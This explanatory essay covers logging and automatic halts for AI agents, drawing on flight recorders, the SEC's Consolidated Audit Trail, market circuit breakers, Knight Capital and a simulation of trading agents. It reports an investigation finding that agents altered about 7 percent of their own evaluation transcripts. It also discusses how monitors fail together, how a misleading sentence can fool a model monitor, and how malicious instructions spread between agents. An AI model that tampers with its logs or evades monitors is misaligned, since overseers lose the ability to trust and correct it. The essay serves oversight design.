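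A recorder also stops when it loses electricity, which may happen just as the emergency begins. American rules therefore require the cockpit voice recorder on airliners built since April 2010 to have its own power supply, which lasts about ten minutes. A Jeju Air Boeing 737 built in 2009, before that cutoff, crashed at Muan in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 people. Both of its recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact, so investigators had no recorder data from the part of the flight they most wanted to understand.

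### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely with all 177 people on board. The cockpit voice recorder was undamaged, but nobody cut its power in time, and its two-hour loop had recorded over the entire flight by the time technicians went to remove it.

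The NTSB still found out why the panel had come off. Boeing workers had opened it at the factory in September 2023 so that others could repair some rivets nearby, and had closed it again without the four bolts that held it in place. When investigators tried to learn who had done this, they found two more gaps in the record. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days and had already overwritten the footage, and nobody had created a document recording the panel's removal.

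Stronger armour would not have prevented any of these losses. A longer recording time would have saved the cockpit audio, and the 25-hour recorders on new aircraft should prevent most losses of that kind. The factory video needed to be kept for months, because the faulty work was discovered only when the panel blew out. The missing document is the hardest of the three problems, because nobody wrote it and a better archive would not have helped.

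Preserving AI agents' logs automatically would help. Warren designed his recorder to switch off in an accident. An agent's log doesn't need to stop, but any mechanism that halts an agent after a suspected incident could also suspend deletion of its logs. The deployer would then not depend on an employee remembering to do so before the retention period ends.

### Keeping an agent away from its own log

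A flight recorder mainly has to withstand accidents, but an agent's log may also need protection from the agent itself. For the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. These agents were taking a hacking test, and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an AI office assistant would do this. But it shows that a developer cannot treat a transcript as accurate just because nobody told the agent to change it. The investigators were also missing a small fraction of the agents' messages and activity.

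The simplest protection is to store the log where the agent has no permission to write or delete. The storage can also block changes by anyone until a set date. From 1997, for example, the SEC required stockbrokers who kept their records electronically to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2022 it has also accepted systems that allow changes, if they keep the original and log who changed what and when.

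Protected storage is not much use if the agent supplies the entries. If the same program runs the agent and writes the log, a fault in it can corrupt both the agent's behaviour and the record of that behaviour. A deployer can instead route every message between the agent, its model and its tools through a separate program that saves a copy before passing the message on, so the agent has no part in writing the log. The separate program records only what passes through it. If the agent starts a script on its own computer, the program will record the command but may miss what the script does, so the computer and the outside services need logs of their own.

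The deployer's own administrators could still delete all the logs, and after an expensive incident the company might want them to. An airline faces the same temptation, but American rules require it to preserve the recorders after an accident until the NTSB takes custody of them, and the NTSB reads them in its own laboratory. A deployer could similarly send a copy of its logs, as they are written, to an auditor, an insurer or the agent's developer. The recipient should not be a party that would benefit from the same deletion, so the developer may be a poor choice if the incident might turn out to be the model's fault.

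### Hash chains

A second party doesn't need to hold the whole log in order to detect changes to it. It can hold a fingerprint instead. A hash function turns text of any length into a short number, always the same number for the same text, and even a tiny change in the text gives a very different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

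h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint of entry number i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints. A much weaker function, which is easier to follow by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new record, divides the sum by 997 and keeps the remainder. The starting value is 0.

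Suppose the office-chair agent logs its spending limit, the number of the supplier it chose, and the total price. It chose supplier 382, which was not on the approved list. Somebody later changes the supplier number in the log to 217, an approved supplier.

| Entry | Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spending limit: 12,000 | 36 | 36 |
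| 2 | Supplier: 382, changed to 217 | 634 | 469 |
| 3 | Total price: 11,400 | 883 | 725 |

The original second fingerprint is 7 × 36 + 382 = 634. With the false supplier number it would be 7 × 36 + 217 = 469, which does not match the 634 in the log. The forger could replace 634 with 469, but the third fingerprint depends on the second, so to hide the change the forger would also have to replace 883 with 725 and then recalculate every fingerprint after that.

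With this weak function, a forger could also find a false record with the same fingerprint. For example, supplier number 1,379 also gives 634. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a record with SHA-256.

However, a computer can recalculate the later fingerprints almost instantly, so anyone who can read and write the whole log can rebuild a consistent chain from the altered entry onwards. They can also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The chain is therefore good evidence only if somebody else has a copy of a recent fingerprint. An auditor who holds the fingerprint 883, for example, can see that a rebuilt chain ending in 725 is false. If the deployer sends the auditor the latest fingerprint every minute, a forger can rewrite only the entries added since the last one was sent without being detected.

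A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was true or complete when the system wrote it. If the agent chose supplier 382 but the log recorded 217 from the start, every fingerprint would still match. A hash chain of Boeing's factory records would not have revealed the missing document either, because it would have linked only the entries that existed. Finding such errors requires comparing the log with records that others made independently, such as the supplier's order history or the bank's list of payments.

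Permanent logs can conflict with privacy law, which sometimes requires a company to erase personal data. Deleting an entry from a simple hash chain makes its link impossible to check. The usual solution is to chain the records' fingerprints rather than the records themselves, so the company can delete a customer's message, keep its fingerprint, and still check the rest of the chain. Somebody could still recover a short deleted record, such as a phone number, by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number. To prevent this, the company can add a long random number to each record before taking its fingerprint, and delete that number along with the record.

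### Who may listen to the cockpit

Like Australia, the United States restricts the use of cockpit recordings. The NTSB may not release the audio to the public, and it publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. If the parties to a lawsuit want more, a judge must first review the material in private, and may let them hear the recording only if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The court must then keep the recording confidential. The FAA may not use a cockpit recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

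International protection is weaker. Under Annex 13, countries may not use cockpit recordings for anything other than the investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. In some countries, a prosecutor can therefore obtain a recording if the authority considers the case serious enough.

Airlines also collect data from thousands of uneventful flights to look for patterns such as unusually fast landings. The FAA's voluntary program for this is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. The analysts normally see what an aircraft did but not the names of the crew. If they need to know why, a gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, looks up the crew and asks them in confidence. Under a 2001 rule, the FAA does not use this data to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

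The arrangement is useful because many people can study the flights but very few can find out who was flying. An airline that let every manager do both would probably learn less, since pilots would have reason to oppose the programme and to say as little as possible when asked.

### Private information in agent logs

The pilots' argument applies to the employees who supervise agents, though not directly to the agents themselves, which have no jobs to lose. The log of the chair purchase would show which manager approved the order and how many seconds he spent looking at it. If his employer used such data to discipline staff, he might start settling awkward questions by telephone, where there is no log.

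The larger problem is that agents handle other people's information. An agent that manages an inbox may log medical news, salary details and passwords, much of it from correspondents who do not know that the agent exists. Sidhu and colleagues warn that incident monitoring raises concerns about user privacy even when organisations replace names with codes or combine data from many people, because researchers have found ways to reverse such measures. Removing a name from an email does little to protect the sender if the text mentions their job, village and illness.

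No law protects these logs as firmly as American law protects cockpit voice recordings, and people outside an investigation may obtain them. In May 2025, a court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations users had chosen to erase. OpenAI's obligation to save new data ended that September. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had presumably never thought of their conversations as evidence.

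The 2025 order did not cover business customers with zero-retention contracts, under which the developer stores nothing. These contracts are a strong protection because the developer has no data for anyone to steal or demand. But after an incident, the developer has no copy to compare with the customer's, and if the customer kept nothing either, there may be no record at all.

A partial solution is for the developer to delete the content as promised but keep a fingerprint of each exchange, protected with a random number that the customer holds. If the customer later gave an investigator its own log, the developer's fingerprints would show whether anyone had altered it. The contract would have to allow the developer to keep fingerprints, and the customer would have to keep the content. For an agent that can spend money or change important systems, it seems reasonable for a developer to require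 both in exchange for deleting its own copy.

Ezell and colleagues leave the question of how to balance thorough analysis, privacy and public accountability to future work. Experience in aviation suggests settling it before an incident, because once a recording exists and people want it, every party has a stake in who hears it.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American regulators have already tried to build a single activity log for an entire industry. In May 2010 share prices plunged within minutes, and almost $1 trillion of market value disappeared. Later that month the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail, which would track every order for shares and options across all US exchanges.

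Regulators had plenty of data before this, but it was in separate systems. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining them as slow, complicated and prone to error. Some systems shared no identifiers, so investigators could not always match an order in one with the resulting trade in another. The system that regulators used to request data from brokers covered only completed trades, leaving out orders that traders had changed or cancelled. Those orders are the main evidence of spoofing, which is placing orders to mislead others about demand and then withdrawing them.

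The audit trail solves this by giving every event an identifier. Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order, and a central database links the reports into one history. An investigation of an agent would need similar links. If the deployer, the developer and an online shop each numbered the same purchase differently, someone would have to match their logs by hand.

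Building it took much longer than the SEC had hoped. The agency adopted the rule in 2012 and told the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to design the system together. They submitted a plan in 2015, and the SEC approved it in 2016. The database began operating in 2020, and in July 2024 its operators reported that it was complete, 14 years after the crash.

It also cost far more than expected. Judge Brasher (2025), in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, noted that the SEC had expected construction to cost at most $65 million, but the operators had spent $518 million by the end of 2022 and still not finished. According to the SEC, its 2016 estimate of running costs was about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was $248 million. Cost-cutting reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

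This is largely because trading grew. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times as many. Anyone planning a shared log for agents should expect a similar problem, since the number of agents and the length of their runs could both grow quickly. Some of the savings have come from keeping less data. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 shortened how long the system must keep data and dropped functions that regulators seldom used.

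The exchanges could vote on how to run the system, while brokers could only advise. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges pass their entire share of the cost on to brokers. Two SEC commissioners dissented, arguing that the exchanges, which controlled the spending, would have too little reason to economise. A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and in July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the plan down. The court found that the SEC had not justified putting the whole burden on brokers and had relied on cost estimates from 2016 even though it knew the real figures. It did not decide whether the audit trail itself was lawful.

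The SEC approved a revised funding plan in March 2026, and the same opponents challenged it within days. In July the Eleventh Circuit refused to suspend the new plan during the case (*American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2026). A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the database at all.

Privacy objections led the SEC to stop requiring investors' personal details in the log. The original plan would have put the names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers of millions of investors in the same database as their trades. The American Securities Association, the brokers' group that sued, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*). The SEC dropped the social security numbers and full birth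 dates in 2020 and most names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it removed the remaining requirements to collect personal details and let the operators delete those they already held.

The database now gives each investor a code. A regulator with a specific reason can follow one code across brokers and exchanges, but has to ask the brokers separately for the name behind it. This is close to the gatekeeper arrangement in aviation, and it would also suit agent logs. Investigators could look for the same failure across many deployers and ask for a user's identity only when they needed it. Asking separately causes delay, since brokers currently have ten business days to answer. Codes would also protect an agent's users less well than they protect traders, because emails reveal much more about a person than share orders do.

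On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run the audit trail itself. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data directly to the agency, and Congress would pay for the system. Randall reports that the plan aims to save more than $100 million a year and was welcomed by the association that had called the database a honeypot. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The SEC has set no date for a final rule.

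The proposal would also require firms to keep most of the clocks they use for trading records within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, check them before the market opens and again during the day, and save the results for at least three years. Clocks used only for orders handled by hand could be up to a second out. Agent logs will need similar rules if investigators are to combine records from several companies. If the deployer's clock runs two seconds ahead of the shop's, it could look as if the agent ignored a manager who cancelled a purchase just after the agent made it.

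## Setting the limits that trigger an automatic halt

Unlike a log, an automatic halt requires somebody to decide in advance what to measure and where to set the limit. American stock markets now have limits on single orders, on the price of each share and on falls in the whole market. Regulators added or tightened most of these after failures that the earlier limits had missed.

### Limits in the stock market

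Some checks take place before an order reaches an exchange. The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders priced far out of range. The broker itself has to control these checks, so customers cannot switch them off.

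The rule does not set the thresholds, and SEC staff leave them to each broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal summary on Mondaq. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of problems found in inspections of brokers, includes limits that were unreasonable for the firm's business. Some firms had no procedure to ensure that a limit they had raised for the day went back down. Others ran several separate control systems and never checked the total across them.

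EU law is more specific about the kinds of checks required. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. According to the FIX Trading Community, which maintains a messaging standard for trading, the regulation's automatic checks include price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and a maximum value for each order. Firms must also count how often an automated strategy has run, and after a preset number of runs the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

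The Limit Up-Limit Down mechanism covers single stocks. The SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains that exchanges may not carry out trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5 percent either way for most large companies and wider for smaller companies and low-priced shares. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

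The whole market halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

### What the Flash Crash showed was missing

The crash of 6 May 2010, which led to the Consolidated Audit Trail, did not trigger a market-wide halt. The Dow was already down 3.9 percent at 2:42 p.m. It fell about another 5.5 percent in five minutes, then regained most of that in a minute and a half. *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, SEC chairman Schapiro's 2010 Senate testimony, put the lowest point at 9.16 percent below the previous close, short of the 10 percent then required for a halt. Posner's *New Market-Wide Circuit-Breaker Proposal*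 describes the plan that followed, which cut the thresholds from 10, 20 and 30 percent to today's levels and shortened the temporary halts, some of which had lasted two hours.

A lower threshold for the index would not have solved the whole problem, because an index averages out moves in individual stocks. Procter & Gamble fell about 36 percent. Another stock opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40. The exchanges had no common rule for pausing a single stock. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading under its own rules while other exchanges carried on, and two weeks later people still disagreed about whether the slowdown had attracted buyers or sent orders elsewhere. That evening, the exchanges cancelled trades in 326 securities made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

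One of the sellers also lacked a useful limit. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a large investor used an automated program to sell stock-index futures at 9 percent of trading volume, regardless of price or time. In ordinary trading, tying sales to volume keeps a seller from swamping the market. But when fast traders began passing the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, which loosened the program's only limit and made it sell faster as the crisis got worse.

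The futures exchange did have an automatic halt that worked at the right speed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, reported that its system paused trading in the main index future for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

Within weeks the exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any large stock that moved 10 percent in five minutes. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* explains that a single mistaken trade, at a price far from the market price, could therefore halt a healthy stock. Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced this rule in 2013, blocks trades outside a price band and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites evidence that more than 90 percent of such episodes end within five seconds, so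 the 15-second wait avoids many pauses.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. Its software went wrong on 1 August 2012, a year after parts of the market access rule began to apply to it. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error back to 2003.

That year Knight stopped using, but did not delete, a function called Power Peg in its order router. The router splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's request had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

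In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to start on 1 August. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

Between about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order.

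Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

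Senior staff saw the positions building up at the start of trading. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where they appeared, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen relied on somebody watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's automatic shutdown for losses covered only certain strategies of one trading group.

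Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. A hard loss limit of $10 million for the router would have been somewhat higher than the $7.5 million Knight had lost in another software error the previous October. At the average rate, the router would have reached that limit in 59 seconds, and an immediate halt would have saved about $450 million. If the halt had taken another minute to work, Knight would have lost about $20 million and avoided 96 percent of the loss.

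The real saving is uncertain because Knight did not lose the money at a steady rate, and much of the loss may have become apparent only when it sold the positions. Its own buying pushed prices up, so shares it had just bought could have looked profitable for a while. A limit on position size avoids this problem. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the existing $2 million limit would have stopped the router almost at once. That limit might also have stopped the router on ordinary days, since the account held positions from several sources.

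The most useful check might have been to compare the orders leaving Knight's router with those that had entered it, which requires no dollar limit. The SEC noted that Knight had no such control. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first under the market access rule.

### False halts and missed halts

Tightening a limit catches more real trouble but also halts more harmless activity. Until the 2019 changes, Limit Up-Limit Down doubled the width of its price bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, when prices move most. Mistaken trades were unusually common in those minutes, and pauses clustered at 9:45, when the bands narrowed, even in stocks that were not especially volatile. The exchanges asked to drop the double bands. Their historical data suggested that early-morning pauses might quadruple, but they expected traders to adjust their prices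 to the narrower bands. The SEC approved the change and asked the exchanges to check later whether traders had adjusted.

Moving a single threshold to prevent needless halts makes missed halts more likely, and vice versa. Nuclear engineers reduce both errors by measuring the same quantity, such as coolant pressure, with several sensors. The reactor shuts down automatically when a set number of them, commonly two out of three or two out of four, show that the measurement is out of range. With only one sensor, a fault could cause an expensive, needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

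Suppose a deployer checks an agent's actions with two monitors, either of which can halt the agent. Each monitor misses 1 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A dangerous action gets through only when both monitors miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. But a harmless action triggers a halt if either monitor flags it, so the false halt rate rises from 5 percent to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent.

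If two of three monitors must agree, a dangerous action gets through when at least two miss it:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

False halts follow the same formula:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions halted | Dangerous actions missed if half of each monitor's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 9.75% | 0.50% |
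| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% | 0.51% |

Halting only when at least two of three monitors flag an action is much better on both counts than relying on one monitor, but it still produces many false halts when danger is rare. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 daily actions are dangerous, a single monitor would halt about 500 harmless actions a day, and two of three would halt about 72. Roughly seven out of eight halts under the two-of-three rule would still be false.

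All of this depends on the monitors making different mistakes. If the deployer runs three copies of the same model with the same instructions, they may all fail on the same input. If they always agree, three are no better than one. The last column of the table shows a milder case, where half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw they all share. The two-of-three rule then misses about 17 times as many dangerous actions as it would with independent monitors, and adding more copies cannot bring the miss rate below 0.5 percent. If only a tenth of the misses are shared, the rule still misses four times as many.

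Different AI models can share errors. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes several layers of protection for markets in which agents trade with each other, an approach that depends on the layers' failures being largely uncorrelated. A deployer is more likely to achieve this with different kinds of monitors. For example, a sentence that misleads a model reading the agent's messages is unlikely to also defeat a payment counter or a limit on the rate of actions.

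### AI agents that trade shares

Wang and Saxena also examined whether agents that trade shares have limits like those that markets require of other software. They reviewed 15 academic designs and found that none could halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. One widely used design took more than four minutes to make a decision. Seven had published code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These were research prototypes that could not place real orders, so the lack of these controls becomes dangerous only when somebody connects one to a brokerage account.

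To find out what harm could result without these limits, researchers first tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. Each model managed 300 shares in a company and received recent prices. When the researchers added an unsourced headline that the company was under SEC investigation, the models sold in 77, 100 and 100 percent of cases, disposing of all or nearly all of the shares.

The researchers then simulated a market for a single stock worth $100, in which ordinary investors bought whenever the price fell below $100. They added up to 800 agents that each made a decision every four minutes and bought or sold as often as the real models had. Without agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1 percent. With 400 agents, it lowered the price by at least 5 percent in every run, because the agents all sold within four minutes, faster than the investors could buy.

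Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of 300 false-headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Its band follows the average price of the previous five minutes, so a fall spread over several minutes lowers the band too. If a price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the average at the end is $96.80. The bottom of the band is 5 percent below that, at $91.96, so the stock has lost 8 percent without reaching it.

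Wang and Saxena tested two controls that worked without the model. A freeze stopped all new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price fell unusually far within a minute, meaning more than three times its normal variation. Hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 percent. Besides the headline, the researchers tried a large seller who had nothing to do with the agents and a bigger outside crash like the one in 2010. The table gives the average largest fall in price, in percent, with 400 agents using the DeepSeek model:

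| Controls | False headline | Large seller | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Hard limits only | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Freeze only | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The hard limits were less effective against the headline because agents sold before they had lost anything. Giving the agents a faster model, so that they decided every minute instead of every four, deepened the outside crash to 35.9 percent. Even then, the freeze and hard limits together held it to 9.2 percent.

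The outcome also depended heavily on what agents did when they reached their loss limit. In the results above, they stopped trading and kept their shares. Many investors instead use a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. When the agents had stop-loss orders at the same 3 percent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. This happened because each wave of selling pushed more agents past their limits, the same problem portfolio insurers had in 1987.

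The freeze sometimes halted trading when there had been no shock. In an hour without one, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, or about four times in a normal trading day. The Google agents bought whenever prices dipped, which moved the price more, and the freeze halted them 2.4 times an hour. Raising the threshold from three to five times the normal variation cut these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 halts an hour and kept most of the protection.

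These results held across nearly all the settings tested. The researchers tried 15 variations of the market and the agents. In 14 of them, the headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. In the other, the agents made decisions at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, and the market crashed in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents but 97 percent with 600. The researchers also had one of the models make its decisions live, in about 10,000 calls, and the market crashed as often as before.

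Still, the simulated stock was thinly traded, and all the agents held it. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash reliably. The simulated investors always returned to buy below $100, but in 2010 some professional buyers withdrew as prices fell. The controls also covered every agent in the market, which no single company could arrange. The simulation is good evidence that similar agents can sell together without the exchange pause catching it, and that limits outside the model can stop them. It cannot predict how many agents would crash a real stock, or which threshold would suit one.

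### Triggers for other agents

Few agent actions have a market price that a monitor can watch, so deployers have to measure something else. Wang and Saxena argue that any agent that can do serious harm should have the same two controls, a hard limit outside the model and an interrupt that does not wait for the model. Some fields already have a version of these controls. Hospital ordering systems, for example, block out-of-range doses no matter who enters them.

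Spending is the easiest quantity to limit. The company buying office chairs could have its payment system refuse any payment that would take the total above $12,000, so that the agent cannot get around the limit by persuasion. The total should include orders that the agent has placed but not yet paid for, unlike Knight's position limits, which left out outstanding orders. It should also cover all copies of the agent together, because 500 copies with a $12,000 limit each would be authorised to spend $6 million.

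A limit on the rate of actions can catch a fault that spends no money at first, such as an agent stuck in a loop or deleting files. Logs of past runs can help set the limit. If 99.9 percent of runs stayed below 40 tool calls a minute, a limit of 40 would halt about one ordinary run in a thousand, or ten a day for a company with 10,000 daily runs. The deployer can then decide whether it has enough staff to review ten halts a day. For some actions, a limit on the total number is better. A request for one delivery of chairs should lead to one order, so a second order is suspicious however slowly the agent places it.

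Traffic between agents needs a limit because one agent can pass a malicious instruction to others. Suppose each message reaches ten agents, and one in five obeys the instruction and passes it on. Each compromised agent then compromises two more on average, and the instruction spreads. If a limit cut this to four agents per message, the average would fall to 0.8, and the spread would normally die out. Wang and Saxena recommend such limits wherever agents depend heavily on each other's output.

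A fixed limit can miss a gradual change, as the exchange pause did in the simulation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for trends as well, such as groups of agents that settle into stable, heavy communication with one another.

Since most halts will probably be false, the response should start small and grow with the evidence. Markets do this by blocking an order, then pausing a stock, then halting everything. Wang and Saxena recommend similar steps for trading agents, and want operators to be able to isolate one agent without shutting down the whole system. For the purchasing agents, the steps might look like this, with numbers that a real company would take from its own logs:

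| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| An order over $12,000, or a second order in the same run | Block the order and ask a manager |
| More than 40 tool calls in a minute | Slow the agent to 10 calls a minute |
| More than 100 tool calls in a minute, or three blocked orders | Freeze that agent and keep its log |
| Total spending by all copies at twice the usual daily level, or five agents frozen within an hour | Freeze all copies |

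The last row is there because five frozen agents in an hour may mean the model they share is at fault, and stopping agents one by one would then be too slow.

A deployer that promises "circuit breakers" should specify what it means by the term. Programmers use it for a design pattern in which software stops calling a service that keeps failing, while AI researchers use it for a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when the model starts to produce harmful content.

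A company can apply all these limits to its own agents, but not to the agents that those agents deal with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems that one organisation runs, platforms that several share under agreed rules, and the open internet. On a shared platform, the members would have to agree on limits for traffic between their agents and let somebody enforce them. On the open internet, no central authority could enforce such limits, and a company can only limit what its own agents send, accept and pay.

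## Whether automatic halts calm a crisis or worsen it

An automatic halt can change people's behaviour before it starts. Investors know that American stock trading stops when the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent, so some may sell at 6 percent while they still can. If enough of them do, the halt helps cause the fall it was meant to interrupt. Economists call this the magnet effect. They disagree about how strong it is, and market-wide halts are too rare to provide much direct evidence.

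### The case for and against

As the Brady task force argued, a pause may bring in buyers. It also gives traders time to find out whether prices are falling because of real news or a mistaken order. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in a 1991 paper, cited in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), that a halt can make more information available to traders who lack it and so lead to better trades.

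The case against halts is that they stop people from trading when they most need to. An investor who bought shares with borrowed money, for example, may have to sell some to repay the loan. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reviewed the theory and found that most models favour uninterrupted trading, because prices cannot reflect new information while a market is closed. The effect of a halt depends largely on why prices are falling. If buyers exist but don't know what is going on, a pause may bring them in. If the news really is bad, a pause only delays the fall and leaves people holding shares they wanted to sell.

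*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed that the possibility of a halt can make prices swing more, because it leads people to trade earlier than they otherwise would. For example, an investor who has to sell 10,000 shares in a day would normally spread the sales out, to give new buyers time to appear. If the market might close in the afternoon, waiting is risky, so she sells more in the morning. Even if nobody panics, other investors do the same. The morning has only its usual number of buyers, so prices fall further than they would have, which brings them closer to the limit that triggers a halt.

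Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers both a large market and a smaller one. Traders move from the large market to the small one, and prices become steadier in the large market and more erratic in the small one. A regulator who watched only the large market might think the halt was working.

### A model of the rush to sell

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of how a halt affects investors than the 2017 version, which sets out the basic model. In that model, two investors trade one stock and disagree about how much it will pay at the end of the day. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more of it. In normal trading, the price is roughly an average of what each investor thinks the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. If the price falls by a set percentage from the opening, the market closes for the rest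 of the day.

Once the market closes, the optimist cannot sell. If he still owed money and the news got worse, he could lose everything, so he sells stock to pay off his debt before the closure. The pessimist is the only buyer, and because nobody is borrowing his cash any longer, he has to put all of it into the stock. He will do so only at a price he considers fair, so the price at closure depends entirely on his opinion, however small his share of the wealth.

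Suppose an optimist thinks a stock is worth $100 and a pessimist thinks it is worth $90. If the optimist has 90 percent of their combined wealth, the stock normally trades at about $99 but falls to $90 when a halt closes the market. If they are equally rich, it falls from about $95 to the same $90. The halt therefore lowers the price more when pessimists hold less of the wealth, which the researchers found surprising.

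The optimist expects this, so he starts selling to reduce his debt well before the price reaches the limit, which lowers the price. Each piece of bad news now also makes a closure more likely, so the price reacts to it more strongly. As a result, the price reaches the limit more often than it would reach the same level in a market without a halt. The difference is negligible when the price is far from the limit and generally grows as the price approaches it. The difference vanishes right at the limit, where the price would almost certainly have reached that level anyway.

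In the model, halts do make very large gaps between a day's highest and lowest prices less common, although they make moderate gaps more common. The 2017 version assumes a market with no other flaws, so it measures the harm from a halt but leaves out benefits such as time to correct an error. In the 2024 version, a halt can make investors as a whole either better or worse off.

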